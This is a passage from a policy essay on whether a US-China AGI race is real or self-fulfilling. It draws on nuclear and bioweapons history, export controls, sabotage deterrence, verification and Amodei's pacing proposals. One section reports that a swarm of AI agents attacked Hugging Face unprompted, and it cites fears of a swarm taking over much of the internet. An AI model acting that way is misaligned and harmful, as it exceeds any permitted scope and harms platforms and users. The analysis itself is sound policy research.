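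Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, later testified that its staff never worked harder to speed up the work than in the months that followed. They tested a bomb in July, and in August the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### Why the work continued

The project did not depend on Germany, partly because officials had found other uses for the bomb while they still feared a German one. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed the Japanese fleet as a possible first target. In September 1944, before Goudsmit had read the Strasbourg papers, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan.

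Groves also had the Soviet Union in mind. Rotblat recalled hearing him say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this down four decades later, but Groves himself testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge, and had run the project on that basis. In May 1945 Szilárd met James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. By Szilárd's account, Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviets more manageable in Europe. Szilárd had helped start the project out of fear of Germany, but in July he organized a petition, which about 70 scientists signed, asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused public terms of surrender.

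The money already spent mattered too. In March 1945 Byrnes, who was running war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that spending on the project was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a result. If it failed, he wrote, relentless investigation and criticism would follow. An official who will have to explain such spending to Congress has a strong personal reason to want a result, even though economists say that sunk costs should not affect later decisions because the money cannot be recovered.

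Past spending can also make it rational to continue a project, because finishing it costs less than building it from scratch. Suppose a weapon costs 20 units to build and is worth 30 to a government that fears a rival but only 10 to one that doesn't. The government would never have started without the rival. But if the rival disappears after 16 units have been spent, finishing costs only 4, and the weapon is still worth 10. By late 1944 the Manhattan Project had built its enormous factories in Tennessee and Washington State and was close to finishing, so the case for continuing did not have to be as strong as it did in 1942.

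The project employed more than 100,000 people, and its scientists had their own reasons to continue. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, many said they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were not troubled by the question of whether to stay.

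Japan was a real enemy, so the government might well have continued the project even if it had reconsidered it from scratch in December 1944. But historians have found little sign that senior officials seriously considered stopping.

An American AGI project could outlast its rival even more easily than a bomb project could. Unlike a bomb project, it would produce something useful before it was finished, namely models that companies could sell and armed forces could use. If officials learned that China was not racing, stopping the project would still mean giving up those benefits as well as the lead.

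### What Moscow had already begun

The American project had much more effect on the Soviet Union than on Germany. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that Moscow had begun its own work well before Hiroshima. Soviet physicists knew about fission from scientific journals, and the Academy of Sciences set up a uranium commission in 1940. The German invasion interrupted their work in 1941, but that autumn Soviet spies obtained British findings on the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin. Stalin's government approved a small project that September.

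Even this early start was partly a reaction to other countries' bomb projects. But Stalin did not give it a high priority, and the new laboratory had only a few dozen scientists and very little uranium.

That changed on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin put a special committee in charge of the bomb programme. His security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, headed the committee, which could claim almost any resources it wanted. In one account that Holloway quotes, Stalin told the programme's leaders that Hiroshima had shaken the world and destroyed the balance of power. By 1950, according to a CIA estimate, the programme employed at least 330,000 people.

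The American bomb explains much of the Soviet programme's size and urgency, though not its existence. It also made a Soviet bomb easier to build, because Soviet leaders now knew for certain that a bomb would work, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed them a detailed description from Los Alamos. Their first bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American design. Holloway thinks that without espionage they could have built one by 1951 or 1952.

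It is harder to say what would have happened if the United States had held back. Stalin's sudden change of pace looks like the reaction of a frightened state, as the spiral model predicts. But the basic science was public, and Stalin already distrusted his allies. Jervis himself later asked whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that he was astonished to realize Jervis's answer was no.

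The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, gave a similar answer about that weapon. He wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed ahead either way. By then he was a leading critic of the Soviet government and had no reason to excuse its arms programme. His testimony is good evidence for the deterrence model, at least under Stalin.

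American restraint would probably have delayed a Soviet bomb by some years without preventing it. The delay could still have been valuable if the two governments had used it to negotiate, though Sakharov's account gives little reason to expect that they would have.

### Did Washington provoke Beijing?

The best evidence that American policy has provoked China is China's response to restrictions on chips. After the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022, Huawei set out to rebuild the whole semiconductor supply chain inside China. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that this shows how hard it is to slow China, and reports that even Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, came close to admitting that the controls had accelerated Chinese AI. China also retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which stopped production at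 some foreign factories.

Chinese companies also found ways around the shortage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limited their computing power, but points out that DeepSeek built a competitive model cheaply by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. The shortage may have encouraged these methods, but American developers want to save computing power too, so Chinese engineers would probably have discovered some of them anyway.

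Those who think that China would have acted the same way regardless can point to its earlier plans. China set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 programme, which aimed at self-sufficiency in key technologies, the following year. The fund has since raised money twice more:

| Year | Capital raised | Increase on the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan | |
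| 2019 | 204 billion yuan | 47% |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | 69% |

If the 2024 round had grown by 47%, as the 2019 round did, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan. By this crude measure, the earlier trend accounts for most of the money, and the 2022 controls could account for the other 44 billion or so. But the 2019 round may already have been partly a response to American pressure, since the United States had cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018 and restricted Huawei in May 2019. The fund also excludes most spending by companies and local governments.

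The controls, which were meant to hold China back, probably changed Chinese companies' behaviour more than the state's aims. China's leaders had wanted domestic chips for years, but the country's AI companies preferred Nvidia's, which were better and came with software their engineers already knew. Once the companies could no longer rely on buying Nvidia's chips, they had their own reason to help Huawei improve, and the state's chip programme gained the willing customers it had struggled to find.

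The United States has since eased some of its controls, which should help show whether fear drives China's push for self-sufficiency. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision that July. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with a 25% tariff. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently been racing.

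China did not relax its own policy in return. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. This supports the view that Beijing wants self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, but a government whose supply had been cut off and restored within four months might do the same out of fear. Chatham House notes that Congress was trying to tighten controls in 2026 while the president was loosening them, so Chinese buyers had little reason to expect the looser policy to last. American policy has been too erratic to show which explanation is right.

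Any effect of declarations that America must win the race is harder to find. China's premier announced the AI+ Initiative, the centrepiece of the country's plan to spread AI through its economy, in March 2024, eight months before an American commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project and more than a year before the White House published its plan for winning the race. DeepSeek was aiming at AGI before either declaration. China's leaders may have discussed the American declarations privately, but no public shift in their aims clearly followed.

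The declarations did not end the Chinese debate about safety either. In February 2025, three months after the commission's report, China presented a new network of AI safety organizations in Paris. Triolo, who was there, points out that American blacklists make it harder for some Chinese organizations to attend international conferences, and that no leading Chinese AI company came to an important safety meeting in Singapore that year. These are real obstacles to cooperation, but he goes too far in thinking that American policy rules out a global safety regime, since the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

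The controls seem to have hastened China's efforts to make its own chips but not, so far, to have led its government to race for AGI. With its own supply of advanced chips, China would be better able to race if its leaders later chose to, and Washington would have less power to stop it. Triolo adds that some supporters of the controls now say they could take a decade to give American developers a clear advantage. That seems too pessimistic, since Chinese laboratories were already complaining about shortages in early 2026. But supporters still have to weigh the computing power China lacks today against the chip industry it is building as a result.

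### A prophecy that could fulfil itself

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by claiming that there was no race to AGI when they wrote in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the best models. They would not expect any of this in a real race. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues added that AI development still lacked the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

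If nobody is racing, the claim that a rival is bound to race needs a good argument, and a state that acts on the claim may cause the rival to race.

This could happen even if the rival's aims stayed the same, because the rival would only need to lose hope of mutual restraint. Under the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum finally settle on, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other side will. Suppose China's leaders see a 50% chance of American restraint. Holding back is then worth 2.5 to them on average, and racing is worth 2. If American declarations lower their estimate to 20%, holding back is worth only 1 and racing is worth 1.4, so China should now race even though its aims have not changed.

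Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident that racing changes the incentives a rival thinks it has than that it changes the rival's real incentives. The real incentives depend on facts nobody knows, such as whether AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage. But if the world's most advanced AI companies say it would, leaders may believe them whether or not it's true.

Very little information can prompt a rival to start racing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. Chinese officials don't need to infer American intentions, because American leaders say publicly that whoever wins in AI will prevail. If China's leaders come to believe that AGI is decisive, they may well have got the idea from American leaders.

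IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism may explain why years of American race talk have had so little visible effect, since people will not rush to copy a rival they think is wasting its money. But it is a fragile protection against a race, because a dramatic enough American success could end it within weeks.

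Advocates of racing may be right that China will eventually pursue AGI seriously whatever the United States does, but racing could make it start sooner. If racing brings the Chinese effort forward by five years, the United States loses five years in which it could have worked on safety without a serious competitor. Racing makes sense only if it adds more to the American lead than it takes away by prompting China to start earlier.

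### What a rival far behind can do

A country that does find itself far behind the leader can try to catch up, steal the leader's work or attack it. Catching up may be easier than the gap suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing work by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, note that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. If so, each new advance takes the leader more computing power and data than the last, while a follower can learn from what the leader has already done.

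Stealing a model is faster. Security experts grade AI companies on a five-level scale, and a company at level five could withstand the best-resourced state hackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that no quick fix would get them to four or five. A thief would still need skilled engineers to improve the stolen model and enough chips to run it at scale. China has the engineers but is short of chips, so it would gain less from a stolen model than an American company would.

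Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader faces a dilemma over security. If spies can get in, rivals will keep pace and the race will achieve little. But if security keeps them out, a rival that is falling behind may see no alternative to force. Strict security could even make an attack easier, because concentrating the leader's work in a few guarded places leaves fewer targets to hit.

They think a rival with no hope of winning has the most reason to strike. It might use hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war stays limited because neither side wants a full nuclear exchange. In a war game they cite, the runners-up in a race for advanced AI regularly ended up fighting the leader.

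An example with invented numbers shows why the rival's prospects matter. Suppose the leader will dominate the rival with probability *d* if the rival does nothing, and the rival counts domination as a loss of 100. An attack has a 60% chance of ending the danger, but also a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war, which the rival counts as a loss of 200. Attacking therefore reduces the expected loss from domination by 60*d* and adds an expected loss of 40 from war, so it is worthwhile only if *d* is above two-thirds. It makes sense for a rival that is 90% sure of being dominated, but not for one with an even chance of escaping.

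In the same example, an attack would be unlikely if it had only a 20% chance of ending the danger. It would then save at most 20, which would never be worth the risk, however desperate the rival was.

Attacks on a rival's AI program seem unlikely to succeed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war or decide when to attack. Cyberattacks look safer than missiles, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few have done great damage, even in wars between countries with strong hackers.

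What each side would know is less settled than the other questions. IAPS expects China to follow American projects closely, because American companies probably cannot keep its spies out. Good intelligence could prevent a needless war if the American project was going badly, but it could also help China time a strike if the project was about to succeed.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. This conflicts less with Katzke and Futerman than it might seem, because a desperate laggard can have more reason to attack than anyone else and still not have enough. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from building their first atomic bombs, although some American officials wanted to and neither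 country could yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Today China and the United States can each retaliate with nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on the other would be far more dangerous.

Another reason for doubt, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction and would not start a war over it. But this protects the country that is ahead only while its rival remains unconvinced. Rendall and colleagues think that a rival that could see an intelligence explosion under way might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

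This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, which *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) draws from a version of the RAND paper. Advisers seem right to explain how powerful AI may become, since leaders cannot prepare for something they do not understand, but leaders who believe in powerful AI are also the ones most likely to consider a preventive attack. Race declarations are probably the worst way to inform them, because they stress how much the loser would lose and offer the loser nothing.

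China could respond to an American push for AGI by moving against Taiwan rather than attacking the United States. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims it as its own territory. Triolo warns in The Cairo Review that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. Export controls add to this danger because China would lose less from the destruction of factories whose best chips it cannot buy. It would still face a devastating war, so AGI is more likely to worsen a crisis over Taiwan than to start one.

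A leader may also threaten a laggard more than the laggard threatens it. Burdette and Demelash find that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting AGI first. A government that has AGI and thinks its safety depends on being the only one with it could strike any country it suspects of following. If its intelligence about its rivals were poor, it might attack a country that had no AGI project at all, much as the Allies were still sinking German heavy water long after Speer had stopped trying to build a bomb.

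## What could stop such a race

Each of the six steps towards a race offers a chance to stop it, but no single measure works on all of them. Better intelligence can correct leaders who mistake weak signs of a rival for strong ones. Signals of restraint can keep other states from responding. Inspections can do that too, and they also help a government that thinks it cannot safely rule out a rival. Threats of sabotage are supposed to make racing pointless. None of these measures does much to weaken the belief that AGI supremacy is vital to survival, and they all work less well the stronger that belief is.

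### Looking for a rival that may not exist

Satellites ended the missile gap because missile sites are large and easy to recognise. AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what a model can do are often imprecise. A column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, adds that a data centre training an AI's successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Spies can count chips and measure electricity use without learning what the chips are being used for.

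An accused government also has trouble proving its innocence. Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s, but it did so partly in secret and kept poor records. When UN inspectors returned in late 2002, they found no stockpiles, but American officials treated the gaps in the records as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something.

Searching can make a secret AGI project seem much less likely, but it may never rule one out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials see a 10% chance that such a project exists, and that a thorough search would have a 90% chance of finding it if it did. If the search finds nothing, their estimate should fall to about 1.1%. A second search of the same quality would lower it to about 0.1%, but only if the two searches were independent, and a project hidden well enough to escape the first would probably escape the second too. If one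 percentage point of the original 10% stands for a project that no search could find, repeated searches can't bring the estimate below about 1.1%.

Under the rule for racing set out earlier, that remainder is enough to keep officials racing if they count only the money. They would hold back only if the chance of a rival were below about 0.8%, and they can never get it below 1.1%. If they also counted the danger of racing, they would hold back at any chance below about 4.2%, which a single good search achieves. So intelligence can stop a race, but only if the government takes that danger into account.

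Officials could make the problem easier by asking whether they would notice a rival project in time, instead of seeking proof that none exists. In the patent-race example, a leader was safe as long as it noticed a hidden follower within about twice the length of its lead, so a country well ahead does not need such proof. Intelligence agencies can much more reasonably be expected to provide timely warning, because large data centres take a long time to build. The main exception is a breakthrough that needs little computing power, which nobody could foresee.

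Better evidence also has to reach the people who are afraid. Eisenhower kept much of his evidence against the missile gap secret. But the public measurements Qian describes have not calmed policymakers in Washington, so publishing evidence may help less than one might hope.

### Signals that cost something

A government can say it does not want a race, but an ambitious government would say the same. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a state can overcome this problem with a "costly signal", an act of restraint that gives up so much that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to perform it. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, and he asked for nothing in return. A Soviet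 leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to make those cuts.

The size of the signal matters. In another invented example, a state can pause its frontier AI work for some months. A state that only wants security counts each month of lost lead as a loss of 1, while an ambitious state, which wants the lead for its own sake, counts it as a loss of 3. Either state gains 12 if the pause persuades its rival to slow down too. The ambitious state would pause for up to four months to hide its ambition, so the rival can't tell the two kinds of state apart by a pause shorter than that. The state that only wants security would accept up to 12 months, so a pause of between four and 12 months shows the rival that it is dealing with that kind of state.

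If fooling the rival were instead worth 40 to the ambitious state, because it could then win the race outright, that state would fake a pause of up to 13 months. This is longer than the security-seeking state would accept, so no pause would be convincing any more. Signals are least effective when both sides think the prize is decisive, even though they are most needed then.

A government could send a costly signal in AI by forbidding training runs above a certain size for a fixed period, in data centres that foreign satellites can watch, or by inviting foreign inspectors into them. A speech about responsible development would not count. Allowing the export of advanced chips gives up something real, but it is an ambiguous signal. When the Trump administration loosened its controls, it also took a 25% tariff and pleased an American company, so Beijing had little reason to see the decision as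 a sacrifice.

A country without an AGI project cannot prove its restraint by giving one up, so the most it can offer is openness. Chinese laboratories already provide some openness by releasing their models for anyone to download, though they do it for commercial reasons and disclose nothing about the state's intentions.

Costly signals mainly affect the fifth step, in which other states respond to a race. They cannot reassure a government that has already decided its rival will race whatever happens, because that government will interpret any restraint as a sign of weakness or deceit.

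### Verifying an agreement

Inspections let states rely less on each other's motives. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, and draw on two studies of arms control to explain what makes inspections possible. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions, and states choose an arms race instead. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the difficulty depends on whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces, since inspectors have to search more places when it is widely used.

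Katzke and Futerman do not expect arms control for AI as a whole, because military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI and the technology is widely used in the economy. They think superintelligence is different because a project to build it would need the very largest clusters of chips, which would distinguish it from most civilian work, and because a system that nobody has built yet cannot be part of the economy. States could limit what inspectors learn about military AI by running it on separate clusters from those used for training. Satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips would each catch some cheating that the others missed.

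Much of this, written in December 2024, is now out of date. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. Post-training has taken much of the share that pre-training lost. In much of post-training, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from the results, so the computers do work very similar to what they do for paying customers. The companies also use their commercial coding models to help build the next generation. An inspector looking for a superintelligence project today might have to look inside the most valuable businesses in the country, which is the kind of inspection that Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse.

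Still, inspections need not be perfect. Under the trust-dilemma payoffs given earlier, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one in nine, or about 11%. Suppose it starts at 10%, and an inspection that would catch half of all cheats finds nothing. Its estimate rises to about 18%, which is enough. But if being the only one to hold back is worth −100 instead of 0, because the loser faces subjugation, the state needs to be about 93% sure. Starting from 50%, it would need four independent inspections of that quality to all find nothing.

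Katzke and Futerman do not think an agreement would need much enforcement. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that states should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. They reply that a state that understood the danger would not want to cheat, as long as it had some confidence in the others, and that the prospect of conflict might be enough of a deterrent. This fits their model, but it assumes that leaders see the danger as the model describes it. A government that believed it could control superintelligence and others could not would have a motive to cheat.

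Someone would also have to build the inspection tools before they were needed. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. It notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to develop the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

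### When one side stopped and the other did not

Biological weapons are the hardest case for restraint. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and confined American research to defence, and over the next few years the army destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing or stockpiling them but did not provide for inspections.

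The Soviet Union responded by expanding its own programme. In the early 1970s its leaders approved a new network of laboratories and factories, called Biopreparat, disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Over the next two decades tens of thousands of people worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

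For some 20 years, many people in the Soviet programme thought they were competing with an American programme that had already ended. Ken Alibek, who rose to be Biopreparat's deputy head, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the American sites and found no weapons programme.

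American intelligence had helped to mislead the Soviets. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and historian of the Cold War, wrote in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the United States used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that it was secretly keeping the programme it had renounced. Such deceptions were apparently meant to make the Soviets waste money on useless research. If Garthoff is right, the false reports undermined the signal that another part of the American government had sent by renouncing the programme.

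The effect of the deception is harder to judge. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, gives scientists a large role in the expansion. The most important was the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who told Soviet leaders that the new science of genetic engineering could produce better weapons. He also wanted money for Soviet molecular biology, which was far behind the West's. The military archives remain closed, so nobody knows whether the leaders believed that the Americans were cheating, or how much it mattered to them. They may well have expanded the program even without the deception.

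After the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union sped up its own program, which gives some support to pessimism about restraint. But the case is better evidence against restraint that sacrifices little and can't be verified than against restraint in general, because Nixon's decision was a poor signal by Kydd's standard. His advisers thought biological weapons added little to a country with nuclear ones, so giving them up sacrificed little, and a government that meant to cheat might have made the same announcement. Outsiders also could not check it, since a laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons.

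The deception also did the United States little harm, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. This is reassuring only to those who, like Fearon, doubt that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence. For them, the risk of being the only one to hold back is much smaller.

### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher remedy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and the other two had earlier urged the United States to spend more on military AI. They argue that no great power would let another build a superintelligence that could dominate it, and that each could prevent this by sabotage. A state might begin with spying and covert tampering, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every state knows this, they argue, none has much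 to gain from racing. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say that states are already in it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states keep deterrence stable by making clear what they would attack and how, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection. It also opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would notice it and might respond with sabotage. The scheme is meant to prevent the fourth step, in which the state races.

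Critics object that comparing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to nuclear deterrence is misleading. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, points out that mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, which gives each side a reason to wait. MAIM requires a state to strike before the other side has attacked anyone, based on a guess about how far a research project has got. It is also unclear what would justify a strike. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a rival would have to choose a threshold and announce it.

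Sabotage may not work well enough either, for the reasons given in the last section and because copies of a model's weights could survive it. The threat of sabotage also gives developers a reason to hide and harden their sites, which leaves the other side less well informed. If an intelligence explosion took only a few months, the saboteur might not notice it in time.

Deterrence also depends on how much the racing state wants to win. Suppose winning is worth 100 to it, the project costs 30, and sabotage would succeed 80% of the time. The project is then worth 20 on average, less than it costs, and the state holds back. If its leaders believe that survival is at stake and put the value of winning at 1,000, the same threat leaves the project worth 200 on average, so they go ahead.

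MAIM has a particular drawback in a race without a competitor. To make the threat credible, governments have to persuade one another that superintelligence would be decisive and that they are watching for it. A country that had not been thinking about AGI would learn from its rivals that it should be. And a government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret AGI project would be supposed to attack it under MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for deterrence only with a "perhaps", and only if states design it carefully. They put more weight on cooperation, which seems right.

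### Slowing down within the lead

Dario Amodei accepts that the rival is real and considers how much caution the lead over it allows. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

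He means to slow the improvement of capabilities rather than halt training. His plan has three steps, which need not come in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where antitrust law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

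Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He expects that slowing down now, even by a year or two, would greatly reduce the risk.

But he would still limit an American slowdown to the length of the country's lead over China. He held a version of this view in February 2025. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he wanted export controls to secure a two-year lead, part of which American companies would use to work on safety. He now puts the lead at six to 12 months at best.

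For the third step, he describes four levels of agreement with China. The New Indian Express reports that they range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on self-improvement, and he offers the SALT arms treaties as a model for it. The column objects that SALT capped missiles, which satellites could count, while no instrument can measure the speed of self-improvement from outside. It adds that the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

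In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes an American law instead. The law would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

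If a company needs 180 days to produce each new model, a mandatory 60-day wait makes the cycle a third longer. If automation cuts those 180 days to 30, the same wait makes the cycle three times as long. The rule slows development only slightly when progress is slow, but greatly during an intelligence explosion, when a government worried about China would most want to repeal it.

Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait of its own and the six-week delay in training its next model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. Smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial".

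The delay probably achieves much less for the industry as a whole, because only one company has postponed one kind of work and its competitors can continue.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay could still be useful as a signal, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that something did move, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the products that bring in money came out as usual. By Kydd's test, this is a weak signal even to other American companies, and a weaker one to Beijing because it comes from a company and not from the government that sets export controls.

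Amodei's first essay doesn't seem to have reassured anyone in Beijing. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War manual" because Amodei also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai took an earlier Anthropic proposal for a joint pause more seriously. It noted that both the United States and China would have to take part under the same conditions, with effective verification, but it also discussed the company's safety message as a matter of long-term positioning.

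A column in The New Indian Express points to a tension in Amodei's plan, which asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It compares the plan with the outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In their model, the laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and losing access to chips does not make it stop. By the column's count, Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. The complaint is reasonable, but a laggard short of chips is also less likely to win if it sprints.

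### Spending part of the lead now

Amodei's limit depends on what Chinese companies would do if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the Chinese companies would slow down too, because so much of their progress comes from following the American ones. It compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models, buy older training data at a fraction of the price, and copy methods already shown to work.

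The essay puts the visible gap between American and Chinese laboratories at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if the Chinese laboratories had no American leader to follow. These figures come largely from IFP, which starts from computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. By IFP's estimate, distillation closes about half of that gap. The evidence for the distillation estimate is scarce, but no one has offered a better estimate.

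These figures also give a rough estimate of how much a slowdown would shrink the American lead. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings from one to 16 is worth a little over three months. American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would then lose about three months of that underlying lead and keep most of it. This assumes that past trends hold and that China does not get many more chips in the meantime.

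Delaying releases might be an even smaller sacrifice. If American companies withheld each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy during that time, and the gap might stay the same or grow. ChinaTalk concedes that this isn't really pacing, because the laboratories would go on improving their models in private. In a race driven by fear, it might even make matters worse, since Chinese officials would see less of what the Americans had and could overestimate it.

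The argument has some weak points. Anthropic says its new safeguards have already cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, Chinese companies will rely less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less, though they should also fall further behind without that data. Chinese companies are closest to the frontier in autonomous coding, where they seem to have copied most. The American lead, several months overall, may therefore be shorter in the skill an AI system would need to improve itself.

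There is a good case for the United States to give up some of its lead now. ChinaTalk concludes that the country could regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with China. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China had to push the frontier forward alone, and that Washington has other ways to manage the problem. A government could try a modest slowdown for a few months and watch whether the gap closed. If it did, the government could end the slowdown, having lost little. The trial would also provide evidence about how the rival behaves when nobody is racing against it, which the argument for racing takes for granted.

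### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

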